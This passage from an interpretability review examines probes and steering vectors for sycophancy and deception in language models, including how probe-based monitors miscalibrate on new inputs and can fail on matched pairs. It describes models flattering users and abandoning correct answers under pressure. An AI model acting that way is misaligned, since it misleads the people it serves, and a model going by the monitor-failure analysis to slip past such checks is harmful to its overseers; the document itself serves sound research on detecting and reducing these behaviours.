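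Jain and colleagues report that flattery produced the largest shifts along the approval-seeking persona's directions, while group pressure produced large shifts along the other two personas' directions. But they measured each shift by subtracting a run with the baseline persona from a run with a sycophantic persona in the same situation. Both runs contain the pressure, so the subtraction removes the pressure's own effect and leaves the way personas and pressures combine. They split their data by situation, but they could have tested whether flattery and group pressure engage different directions by training a probe to detect giving in under seven of the pressures and testing it on the eighth.

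*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its evidence is also too indirect to settle the question. It reports that sycophancy and conformity move activations away from a neutral baseline in similar directions, and infers a shared "compliance subspace". However, any text that both kinds of pressure add to the neutral prompt would also produce a common shift.

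### Two readings of success

A probe may transfer between two conditions because they share a representation of the behaviour or because their datasets share a confound. In *Rift* (2026), for example, probes for lying transferred between geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. However, every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so a probe that detected the game would get the same scores. *Rift* acknowledges this and suggests testing on a different format of deception.

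Changing the form of influence makes a shared confound less likely but does not rule it out. The prompts may cite a user's opinion, a panel of experts or a textbook, but they all include the claim that the answer is B. A probe that detected only this claim would transfer across all three kinds of prompt and look like a general probe for social influence.

A researcher therefore also needs conditions to which the probe should not transfer. If a probe detects a social driver, it should transfer from a user's opinion to the views of peers, but it should not respond to six copies of "The answer is B" that are attributed to no one. High scores on the social conditions and low scores on the unattributed claims would be much better evidence of a social probe than uniformly high scores. None of the transfer studies here tests a probe on unattributed claims.

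### Several readings of failure

Failed transfer can have causes other than separate mechanisms, although researchers often take it as a sign of them. If they report only accuracy, a shifted threshold can look like failed transfer, so AUROC is the first thing to check. A low AUROC is still ambiguous, because the probe may have been poor.

A probe that uses all the dimensions of an activation can combine a general signal with cues that exist only in its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that restricting a deception probe to a few principal components of the training activations made it transfer almost as well as probes trained on the target data. The right components were hard to find, and measuring how well they separated the labels was not enough to identify them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*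 (2026) similarly found that deception and sycophancy probes transferred better when the activations were first projected onto directions derived from personas. In both cases, a different probe on the same activations transferred better, so the original failure was at least partly due to the probe.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the training and test datasets share a signal, but with opposite signs. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one deception dataset scored 0.298 on another in a model with 27 billion parameters. The choice of layer did not seem to be the cause, because retraining at the second dataset's best layer did not help. The paper concludes that the model represents types of deception in increasingly disjoint regions as it gets larger. But unrelated directions should give about 0.5, whereas reversing this probe's output would give 0.702.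 The shared signal could easily be a confound, such as length, if the deceptive examples are longer in one dataset and shorter in the other.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on sycophantic lies in Llama-3.3-70B did not transfer to other kinds of true and false statements, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. The paper infers from this that domain-general directions exist. Baez and colleagues' Llama results show the same pattern, since the probe trained on both subtypes scored 0.92 on each.

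A probe that works on every subtype after joint training need not have found a single shared representation, though. Suppose factual sycophancy moves the first coordinate of the activation between −2 and +2 and has no effect on the second, opinion sycophancy does the reverse, and both coordinates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on either subtype has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other. Joint training can produce a probe with w = (1, 1), which has an AUROC of Φ(2) = 0.977 on both subtypes because it adds the two unrelated signals.

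An intervention can show that different kinds of influence share weights even when the matrix shows no transfer between them. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The rate at which Llama gave in to pushback fell from 84.7% to 48.6%, and the rate at which it gave in to an argument for a wrong answer fell from 89.7% to 55.4%. Qwen's rates fell from 38.1% to 14.8% and from 72.1% to 45.5%, respectively. Zeroing random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. So both forms of influence depend partly on the same weights as a plain suggestion, although a probe trained on plain suggestions had chance accuracy on both.

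Shapira and colleagues say that probes generalise less reliably than their pruning method. The comparison somewhat favours pruning, because they chose the weights to prune using examples that included follow-up challenges, while they trained the probe only on single-turn examples. Neither set of examples included arguments for a wrong answer.

The same pruning made both models less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When Shapira and colleagues chose weights using only claims from such sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set, compared with about 1% of weights chosen using plain factual questions. They argue that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answer given new information. If so, much of what a sycophancy probe detects may be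 a content driver that also operates when no user has expressed a view.

Their tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 partly support this. The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when a prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the user believed it. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate. But the user still had more influence than a friend or stranger with no credentials, which is hard to explain by evidence alone.

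In another test, it made little difference whether the model's answer would go to the user or only to a private grader. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence against approval-seeking. But the test may have been too weak to detect it, because the prompt stated in both conditions that the model's score depended only on factual correctness. Bito and colleagues included no such statement in their fruit vote, and the audience did make a difference for most of the models they tested.

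### Probes as monitors

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't identify a cause. If an operator wants to send sycophantic replies to a human reviewer, the probe only has to find them. It can do this by relying on apologetic phrases, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads to produce the reply. This is a good defence of many probes, but the operator still needs to know how often the probe will be wrong on inputs that differ from its training data.

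An operator usually sets a probe's threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate, meaning that the probe flags a set share of harmless examples, say 5%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate when the harmless inputs change. It warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from real users' messages.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured transfer between domains for probes that detect whether a model complies with a request. It trained a probe in each of 20 domains and tested it in the other 19, for 380 combinations. Average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, and was at least 0.79 in every combination. The false-positive rate was less stable. A threshold set for a 5% rate in the training domain gave a median of 7% in the other domains, but 26 to 31%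 at the 95th percentile of combinations.

Such a difference matters a lot when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 replies in 10,000 are sycophantic and the probe catches 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 harmless replies, so about 15% of the replies it flags are sycophantic. With a rate of 26%, it flags 2,574 harmless replies, and the share falls to about 3%.

The operator also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. The safest choice is the highest score among n independent examples. The true false-positive rate at that threshold can exceed α only if all n examples fall below the top α of scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires 29 examples for a rate of 10% and 59 for a rate of 5%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applies this requirement to monitors for AI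 agents, and one of its datasets fails with only 23 independent examples. Adding paraphrases of those 23 would not help, because paraphrases are not independent examples. Another dataset had enough examples, but a threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate still flagged 18.67% of the harmless test cases (14 of 75), which would be very unlikely if the test cases resembled the examples used to set the threshold.

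Recalibrating a probe on new inputs can correct a shifted threshold, but it doesn't help when the probe no longer scores positive cases above negative ones. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), safety probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test but only 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched pairs, and errors remained high after recalibration on such pairs. A sycophancy monitor could similarly fail to distinguish a sycophantic reply from a polite one that concedes a point because the user is right.

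An operator who sends flagged replies to a reviewer needs only prediction and can ignore the cause. But choosing between hiding the speakers' names and deleting the repeated lines requires knowing the cause, because each remedy works only if it removes something that was affecting the answer.

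## Why decoding does not identify a cause

Even if a probe detects speakers' names perfectly, passes every control for confounds and transfers to every kind of speaker, its score cannot show that the names affected the model's answer. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that this problem arises because researchers fit the probe to stored activations without reference to what the model does with them. He adds that early probing studies largely assumed that the model uses whatever the probe finds.

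A probe for a cue c estimates an association,

P(c = 1 | h),

which is the probability that the prompt contained the cue, given the activation h. A probe for behaviour estimates P(y = 1 | h), where y is the model's output. Neither quantity describes what the model would output if h were different.

### Three graphs with the same probe score

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. Let the cue be a named expert who endorses B, and let the output be whether the model switches to B. Let m be the activation's component along the probe's direction. At least three graphs would let a probe detect the expert and predict the switch:

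- The cue acts through the direction: cue → m → output. This is what "use" means.
- The cue changes m but affects the output by another path: cue → m, and cue → k → output. For example, an attention head might copy the letter B from the expert's line (this is k), while m registers only that an expert is present.
- The direction records a decision that the model has already made: cue → decision → m, and decision → output. The model might settle on B at layer 16, and a probe at layer 20 would pick up the consequences.

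| Graph | m predicts the output | Adding the expert changes the output | Editing only m changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue acts through m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cue acts by another path | Yes | Yes | No |
| m records a decision | Yes | Yes | No |

Probes and prompt experiments supply the first two columns of answers, which are the same for every graph. Editing m would show whether the cue acts through it. If it doesn't, the researcher could edit the other component to find out what m is. That edit would change m if the component is an earlier decision, but not if it is the copied letter.

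The order of the layers narrows the possibilities a little, because an activation at layer 10 cannot record something the model computes only at layer 16. But it could record a decision made at layer 8. Zeng's probes predicted whether Llama would obey an instruction, and this result is equally consistent with the activations causing obedience or recording a decision already made.

### A perfect probe for an unused feature

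In a toy model, the activation has two coordinates, (s, r). The social coordinate s is +1 if the prompt names speakers and −1 if it doesn't. The structural coordinate r is +1 if the prompt repeats the claim and −1 if the claim appears once. The output is sign(r), where + means the model switches its answer. A researcher collects 1,000 prompts, and s and r agree in 95% of them.

| s | r | Output | Original prompts | Crossed prompts |
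|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Switch | 475 | 250 |
| +1 | −1 | Keep | 25 | 250 |
| −1 | +1 | Switch | 25 | 250 |
| −1 | −1 | Keep | 475 | 250 |

A probe with weights (1, 0) detects the speakers in all 1,000 original prompts, and its reading matches the output in 475 + 475 = 950 of them, or 95%. Erasing s changes the activation to (0, r), but the output is still sign(r), so no answers change. The 95% match therefore does not show that the speakers cause most of the switching.

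The crossed prompts show the mistake. The probe still detects the speakers every time, but s now matches the output in only 250 + 250 = 500 cases, the number expected by chance.

Unlike in the three graphs above, the speakers in this model have no effect on its output. The association arises because the researcher repeated the claim in most of the prompts that named speakers. A crossed design removes such an association, but it would not distinguish the three graphs, because the cue affects the output in all of them.

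In this case, the original data would have been enough if the researcher had measured r. The model switches in all 500 prompts with r = +1, including the 25 without speakers. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, give a general form of this inference for brain recordings. If a feature doesn't improve the prediction of a response once the other measured features are known, it is not a direct cause of the response relative to the set of measured features. But a feature that does improve the prediction isn't necessarily a direct cause, because it may share an unmeasured cause with the response, and a real activation has thousands of unlabelled coordinates.

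Language models can also carry information that has no effect on a particular choice. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, analyse the last step of next-token prediction, where the probability of a token y depends on the dot product of the prompt's final vector f and a vector g(y) for that token. They prove that some components of f may not contribute to any probability. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a large model probably has few such components, if any. But the log-odds of A over B are

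f·(g(A) − g(B)),

so only one direction in f matters for a choice between those two letters. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a probe on f could find a direction for "expert" that is perpendicular to this one. Changing f along that direction would have no effect on the choice between A and B.

### Weights and patterns

It is tempting to look for the signal in the coordinates to which the probe gives the largest weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this fails. Suppose an activation has the coordinates

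h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n,

where z is the signal and n is unrelated noise. As in the earlier example of two perpendicular probes, the best probe is h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise. Its two weights are equally large, although h₂ contains no signal.

The coordinate without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the average activations for two labels are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first coordinate's average differs. The noise in the two coordinates is strongly correlated. The first coordinate alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second 0.04. The best linear combination gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92.

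Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal from the data. They contrast it with a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. For a single probe, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance of one coordinate with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. For h₁ − h₂ the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in h₁.

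The difference between the two labels' average activations is proportional to the covariance of each coordinate with the label, so a difference-of-means vector is already a kind of pattern. This makes it better than fitted weights for locating a signal, but it is no protection against confounds. In the toy model, the average activation is (1, 0.9) with speakers and (−1, −0.9) without them, which gives

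w = (2, 1.8).

The vector correctly reflects that both coordinates vary with the label, but almost half of it is repetition. It still classifies every original prompt correctly, with scores of 3.8 and 0.2 for prompts with speakers and −0.2 and −3.8 for prompts without them. Accuracy on these prompts therefore cannot distinguish it from the clean probe, (1, 0).

The difference matters when the researcher uses the vector to edit activations. Subtracting (2, 1.8) from an activation with r = +1 changes r to −0.8, so all 500 switches disappear. Because the vector came from a perfect speaker probe, the researcher might conclude that the speakers caused the switches, but the edit worked entirely through repetition.

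Other ways of fitting a probe can have the same problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analyse the max-margin probe, which places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two labels. They assume the concept's own features separate the labels perfectly, so other features cannot improve accuracy. The probe still puts weight on a correlated feature if that feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary, because using both widens the gap.

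In the toy data, the 50 mismatched prompts prevent this, and the max-margin probe is exactly (1, 0). But a random sample of 20 prompts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no mismatch, in which case the max-margin probe weights s and r equally. Kumar and colleagues note that logistic regression on separable data converges to the max-margin solution only in the limit of unlimited training. Its first step from zero weights follows the difference of means, so if training stops early, the probe is likely to keep some weight on repetition even with the full dataset.

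Haufe and colleagues also warn that a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. An interpretability researcher who ablates the coordinates with the largest weights takes a similar risk. The reverse mistake is to conclude that a coordinate carries the signal because erasing it changes the output. If a model's output were sign(h₁ − h₂), erasing h₂ would change some answers because the model could no longer cancel the noise, not because h₂ carried the signal.

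### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Its running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

At the level of association, a researcher only observes. If a probe predicts refusal from layer 12, the researcher may claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that layer 12 computes it. At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h′ and measures

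P(y | do(h = h′)),

where "do" marks a value that somebody has imposed. A change in refusals supports the claim that this edit affects refusal on the tested prompts. It doesn't establish that the edited component is the only mechanism, or that the edit would work on new jailbreaks.

In the toy model, 95% of the original prompts with speakers produce a switch, so P(switch | s = +1) = 0.95. Setting s to +1 in every activation leaves r unchanged, and r is +1 in half of the prompts, so P(switch | do(s = +1)) = 0.50. For s = −1, the observed probability is 0.05 and the probability under intervention is again 0.50. The association between s and switching is therefore 90 percentage points, although s has no effect on switching.

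Without editing the activation, a researcher could infer its effect on the output from their association only by assuming that nothing else influences both. That assumption is hard to defend in a transformer because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both.

Counterfactual claims concern a single case that has already happened. An example is the claim that a model that switched its answer to B on a particular prompt would have kept its original answer if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues argue that such claims need a structural model, which specifies how the variables depend on one another and what stays fixed, and that most such claims remain unverifiable.

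This argument seems too pessimistic about the simplest cases. Researchers have the model's full computation, and if it always chooses the most probable token, they can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the result. They don't have to reconstruct unobserved noise, as they would for a patient who took a drug. The argument is much stronger for claims about concepts. "Would the model have switched if it had not registered the expert?" has no single answer until someone decides which activation counts as not registering the expert. In the toy model, the answer also depends on r. The model would still have switched if removing the speakers would have left the repeated lines in place, but not if it would have removed the lines too.

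In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the evidence supported. Some of this gap may be due to vocabulary. They place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, for instance, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to immature terminology, not to unreliable findings.

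### Why randomising the cue is not enough

Adding a cue to randomly chosen prompts shows the cue's average effect on the output and on m. This does not establish that the cue affects the output through m, because the experiment randomises the cue but not m.

Weichwald and colleagues faced the same limit in an experiment that recorded the brain activity of 18 people while they either rested or planned a reaching movement. Comparing the two conditions identified features of the recordings that the instruction affected. The comparison could not distinguish features the instruction affected directly from those that changed only because other brain activity had changed. Their rules allow an even weaker conclusion about features that vary with a person's response, namely that they might be causes of it.

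Some simple algebra makes the gap visible. Let c be 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if not. Suppose the cue raises both m and some other component k by 1, and that the output depends on them as

y = βm + γk.

Randomising c reveals the total effect, β + γ, but not the size of each part. For example, Hu and Qu's expert panel raised harmful revision by 12.9 points over the speakerless lines. Even if a probe detected the panel perfectly, β could be 12.9 and γ zero, β could be zero and γ 12.9, or β could be 20 and γ −7.1. Hiding the experts from the prompt would have the same average effect in all three cases, but the effect of erasing m would differ.

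Statisticians call the part of an effect that passes through m the mediated or indirect effect. One common definition is

y(c = 0, m = m₁) − y(c = 0, m = m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the values that m takes with and without the cue. The first term describes a run on a prompt without the expert in which m nevertheless has the value it would have had with the expert. No ordinary prompt produces that combination, so the researcher has to create it by editing the activation.

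Statistical adjustment can seem to avoid the edit. The researcher records c, m and y for many prompts and fits a regression that predicts y from the other two. If m keeps a large coefficient and c loses its own, the usual conclusion is that the effect passes through m. But suppose the model's uncertainty about the question, u, also affects both:

m = c + u and y = c + u.

Here m does not appear in the equation for y, and editing m would leave the output unchanged. But because y always equals m, the regression gives m a coefficient of 1 and c a coefficient of 0, which looks like complete mediation. Randomising c does not help, because nobody has randomised u.

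Wang and colleagues swapped the last token's whole activation at the final layer. Every effect of a cue on the next token passes through that activation, so it mediates the effect trivially. Showing that an effect passes through one direction or component would be informative, but swapping the whole activation cannot test that.

### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe recovers a cue from held-out activations, and the controls rule out confounds, then information about the cue is linearly available at that layer and token. Later attention heads and neurons also begin by taking weighted sums of the activation, so they could in principle recover the cue in the same way, but the probe result does not show that the model uses it.

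Belinkov reports evidence that probes can decode a property that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training datasets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was no help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the trained models' activations. However, Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, the more consistent a model's predictions were with it. Decodability can therefore make it more likely that a model uses a feature, but no one could say in advance how much more likely for a new cue.

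Comparing probes across layers shows where information becomes easy to decode. Suppose a speaker's expertise is hard to decode from the last token until layer 12 and easy afterwards. This suggests that the model brings the information to that token, or puts it into linear form, at about layer 12. The model might already have held it at another token or in a nonlinear form, so layer 12 is a place to start looking for the information's origin, which may be earlier.

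A probe is most useful for suggesting which directions to intervene on. An activation with 4,096 dimensions has too many possible directions to test without a guide, and a probe narrows them to a few. The toy model illustrates one reason to fit these candidate directions on crossed prompts. On those prompts, the average activations are (1, 0) with speakers and (−1, 0) without them, so the difference-of-means vector becomes (2, 0), and subtracting it no longer changes any answers.

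## Steering along a probe's direction

To find out whether a direction can affect a model's output, researchers add it to the activations during a run and compare the result with an unedited run. They call this steering. The usual edit is

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activation, v is the direction and α sets the size of the push. The later layers then process h′ as they would any other activation.

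Steering along a probe's weights always changes the probe's own score, because w·h′ = w·h + αw·v. The informative result is a change in the output, which supports the claim that steering by this amount, along this direction and at this layer, is enough to alter the output on the tested prompts. It does not establish that the model relies on the direction without steering.

The gap between those two claims depends largely on the size of the push. A cue such as a panel of experts moves the activation along v by some amount. If a researcher runs a prompt without the panel and adds exactly that amount along v, the change in the output estimates the part of the panel's effect that passes through the direction, but the change from a much larger push does not.

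### Direction, layer and dose

Researchers usually take v from a probe's fitted weights or from the difference between two groups' average activations. They also choose a layer and whether to edit the activations at only the last prompt token or at every token, including those of the reply.

The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the model's activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three models whose activations had typical lengths of about 10 (Llama-3.1-8B), 40 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 40,000 (Gemma-3-12B) at the chosen layers. A push of length 4 would be large in Llama but negligible in Gemma, so they set each push as a fraction of the activation's length.

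For questions about causes, a more useful unit for α is the natural gap, the distance between the two groups' averages along v. If v has length 1, the gap is v·(μ₁ − μ₀). If v is the plain difference of means, α is already measured in gaps. Setting α to 1 then moves the average activation without the cue to the average with it, and setting α to 4 overshoots by three gaps.

### Controls for a push

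Almost any large disturbance to a model's activations can change an uncertain answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models toward abstaining from factual questions. On questions where the models had given inconsistent wrong answers, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same effect on neutral text raised them by only 7, 9 and 1 points. At higher strength, however, the random direction also shifted uncertain answers far more than confident ones. A vector that seems to reduce conformity on hard questions may therefore just be disrupting uncertain answers.

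The standard control for steering along a probe's direction is to steer with random vectors of equal length. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares a sycophancy vector with three random directions at the same layer and magnitude, all nearly perpendicular to it (cosines below 0.03).

Outperforming a random vector may not be enough to show that a steering vector's effect is specific. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four other directions of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector and 0.612 to 0.665 for three comparison directions with some structure of their own. A vector for "expert" should likewise be compared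 with vectors for length, repetition and some other kind of speaker.

Steering can also damage the model, which may then stop agreeing with the user only because its replies no longer make sense. *Don't Blame The Preferences* therefore uses a language model to score each reply's coherence and measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model.

Part of the damage is related to the activation's length. If v has length 1 and is perpendicular to h, the edited activation has length √(‖h‖² + α²), so a push as long as h turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that the length mainly affects how stable the generated text is. But large turns at a fixed length can make the text much less fluent than turns that allow a modest increase in length, so holding the length fixed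 is not a safe remedy.

The last control is to test behaviour that steering should not change. Researchers often use unrelated questions or neutral text, but a closely related behaviour is a harder test. For a sycophancy vector, the obvious choice is agreement with users who are right.

### Readable in many places, steerable in few

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared steering in different parts of the same model. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that became incorrect.

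Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time. Logistic probes for sycophantic replies reached 99.6% accuracy on Gemma's residual stream and 97.3% on its MLPs. Only a small subset of attention heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

Genadi and colleagues then steered each component along its probe's weights.

| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma | Sycophancy rate, Llama |
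|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System message asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The MLP and residual probes were nearly perfect classifiers, yet steering along their directions worked about as well as steering along random ones. Steering the attention heads worked better, and its effect varied more consistently with steering strength. In Llama, however, steering the heads in a random direction accounts for 9 points of the 26.7-point drop.

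The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. Assuming that size, Llama's rate fell from 44 in 85 to 21 in 84, while Gemma's fell from 35 in 86 to 31 in 90, which could easily be chance.

The same counts suggest that the push had different effects on the two models. Llama gave 20 more correct second answers, because it kept 22 more of its correct first answers and corrected two fewer of its wrong ones. Gemma gave 18 more, but ten of these were corrections of wrong first answers, so most of its improvement did not come from greater resistance to the user.

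In one published reply, Gemma still apologised after steering and told the user that they were "absolutely correct to question me", but then repeated its correct answer about dinosaurs. Steering changed the answer in that case without removing the apology, which is some evidence about what the direction contains.

The comparison does not quite establish Genadi and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of sycophancy is localised in the heads. They searched over the number of heads and the strength of the push, and edited many heads at once, whereas the main MLP and residual experiments edited one layer at a time. Editing several MLP layers made Llama less accurate. Also, a head in Llama affects later layers only through a fixed linear map into the residual stream, so adding a vector to the head's output is the same as adding some other vector to the residual stream. The residual stream in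 Llama must therefore be steerable, and the probe there supplied a poor vector.

They also found that the heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's objection and to the model's own apologetic words. They suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection. But steering changes a head's output after the head has attended to those tokens, so any reduction would have to occur in later heads. Measuring attention during steering would test their explanation.

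### A sycophancy vector that lowers agreement with the truth

Most sycophancy experiments measure only whether the model agrees less with wrong or arbitrary opinions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) also measured agreement with the opposite statement. A user "having a casual conversation" with a friend claims either that the Earth is flat or that it is round, or either that cats are better than dogs or that dogs are better than cats. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers yes or no and explains its view.

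Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven of the 25 topics, mostly matters of taste, met this standard. Llama's 90% agreement that books are better than films reflected a stable preference rather than sycophancy, since it also tended to reject the reverse claim.

The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. With α = 2, or twice that difference, average agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%. Agreement with correct statements of fact, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 20% overall and by 14.3% in a comparison where the baseline was 95.7%.

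This is good evidence that the vector is not specific to sycophancy. That result was almost guaranteed, because the researcher built the vector from all agreement and all disagreement. Testing only false claims of fact would have missed the problem, because the model already rejected those almost every time. The effect on sycophantic topics also appeared at a natural dose, with agreement below 50% at half a gap. In a smaller test, the real vector produced a difference of 74.6 points between the two kinds of agreement, while a random direction produced a difference of only 7.3.

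Buchan also concludes that the vector does not push uniformly toward disagreement, because two sets of statements with similar baselines responded so differently. This inference is weaker, because a uniform push could produce roughly the same pattern. If the push subtracted 5 from the log-odds of agreement on every statement, a statement with 93.2% agreement would fall to about 8%, while one with 99.9% agreement would fall only to 87%. With 20 trials per statement, an agreement rate of 99.9% is indistinguishable from one of 97%, so statements with similar measured baselines can differ greatly in log-odds. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly would show whether the push is uniform.

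In a further analysis, activations before sycophantic agreement occupied a different subspace from those before factual agreement, but the steering vector projected about equally onto both. Buchan takes this to mean that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement but that steering with this vector cannot make use of the distinction. However, the sycophantic statements are about pets and seasons and the factual ones are about vaccines and the moon landing, so the subspaces might differ only because the topics do.

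The prompt's framing also affected the results. Without the casual friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5%. Under this neutral framing, steering at α = 1 cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% reduction under the casual framing. Buchan suggests that the casual framing partly protects factual agreement. But the 3% reduction is hard to reconcile with the main dose experiment, where agreement with correct facts fell to 78% at the same strength.

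### Steering agreement and praise separately

Vennemeyer and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They separated three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5) when the model can answer correctly, genuine agreement is repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise is flattering the user. The team kept only questions that the model answered confidently and correctly under a neutral prompt, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour.

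In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25. The praise vector was close to perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along each vector changed its own behaviour and left the other two nearly unchanged. The researchers measured this with a selectivity ratio,

s = |change in the target behaviour| / |largest change in another behaviour|,

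averaged over layers. For sycophantic agreement it was 23.1 in Qwen3-30B, 26.3 in Qwen3-4B and 6.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. For praise it was between 11.5 and 36.8.

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement looks solid, because steering toward praise did not raise sycophantic agreement, which had plenty of room to rise. The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other is much less certain. Before steering, the model accepted essentially every true claim and rejected every false one, so the researchers pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single vector for general agreement would have looked selective in both tests, because genuine agreement had almost no room to rise and sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall.

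Suppose the log-odds of agreement are +6 for true claims and −6 for false ones. Adding a vector that raises both by 6 increases agreement with false claims from 0.2% to 50%, while agreement with true claims can only rise from 99.8% to nearly 100%. Subtracting the vector cuts agreement with true claims to 50% and leaves agreement with false ones near zero, so one vector would appear to control two separate behaviours.

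Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed from each vector its components along the vectors for the other behaviours, and steering remained selective. This is evidence against a single shared axis, but the ceiling effect remains, because the modified vector might still have raised genuine agreement if there had been room for it to rise.

Their test on TruthfulQA questions is more useful, because the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of replies and with true ones in 5.8%. At α = −32, sycophantic agreement fell by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Averaging this result with the one from the opposite push gives a selectivity of 25.7. But genuine agreement was much rarer without steering. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by about 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%, a ratio of about three. The effects are also small for a push of 32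 times the difference between the group averages.

The two studies are compatible. Buchan combined all agreement into one vector and steered at an early layer, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and genuine agreement share a direction. A vector from a later layer, built to contrast the two, might do better on Buchan's test, but neither study included that experiment.

### The best probe and the best push

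If a probe's direction steers badly, a different direction from the same data may work. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a continuous family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction compensates for noise, as a trained probe does. As λ grows, it approaches the difference of means. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

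One study measured each direction's AUROC as a probe and its effect as a steering vector, for truthfulness and sentiment. To keep the comparison fair, the study made the side effect of steering equally large for every direction. It measured this side effect as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences.

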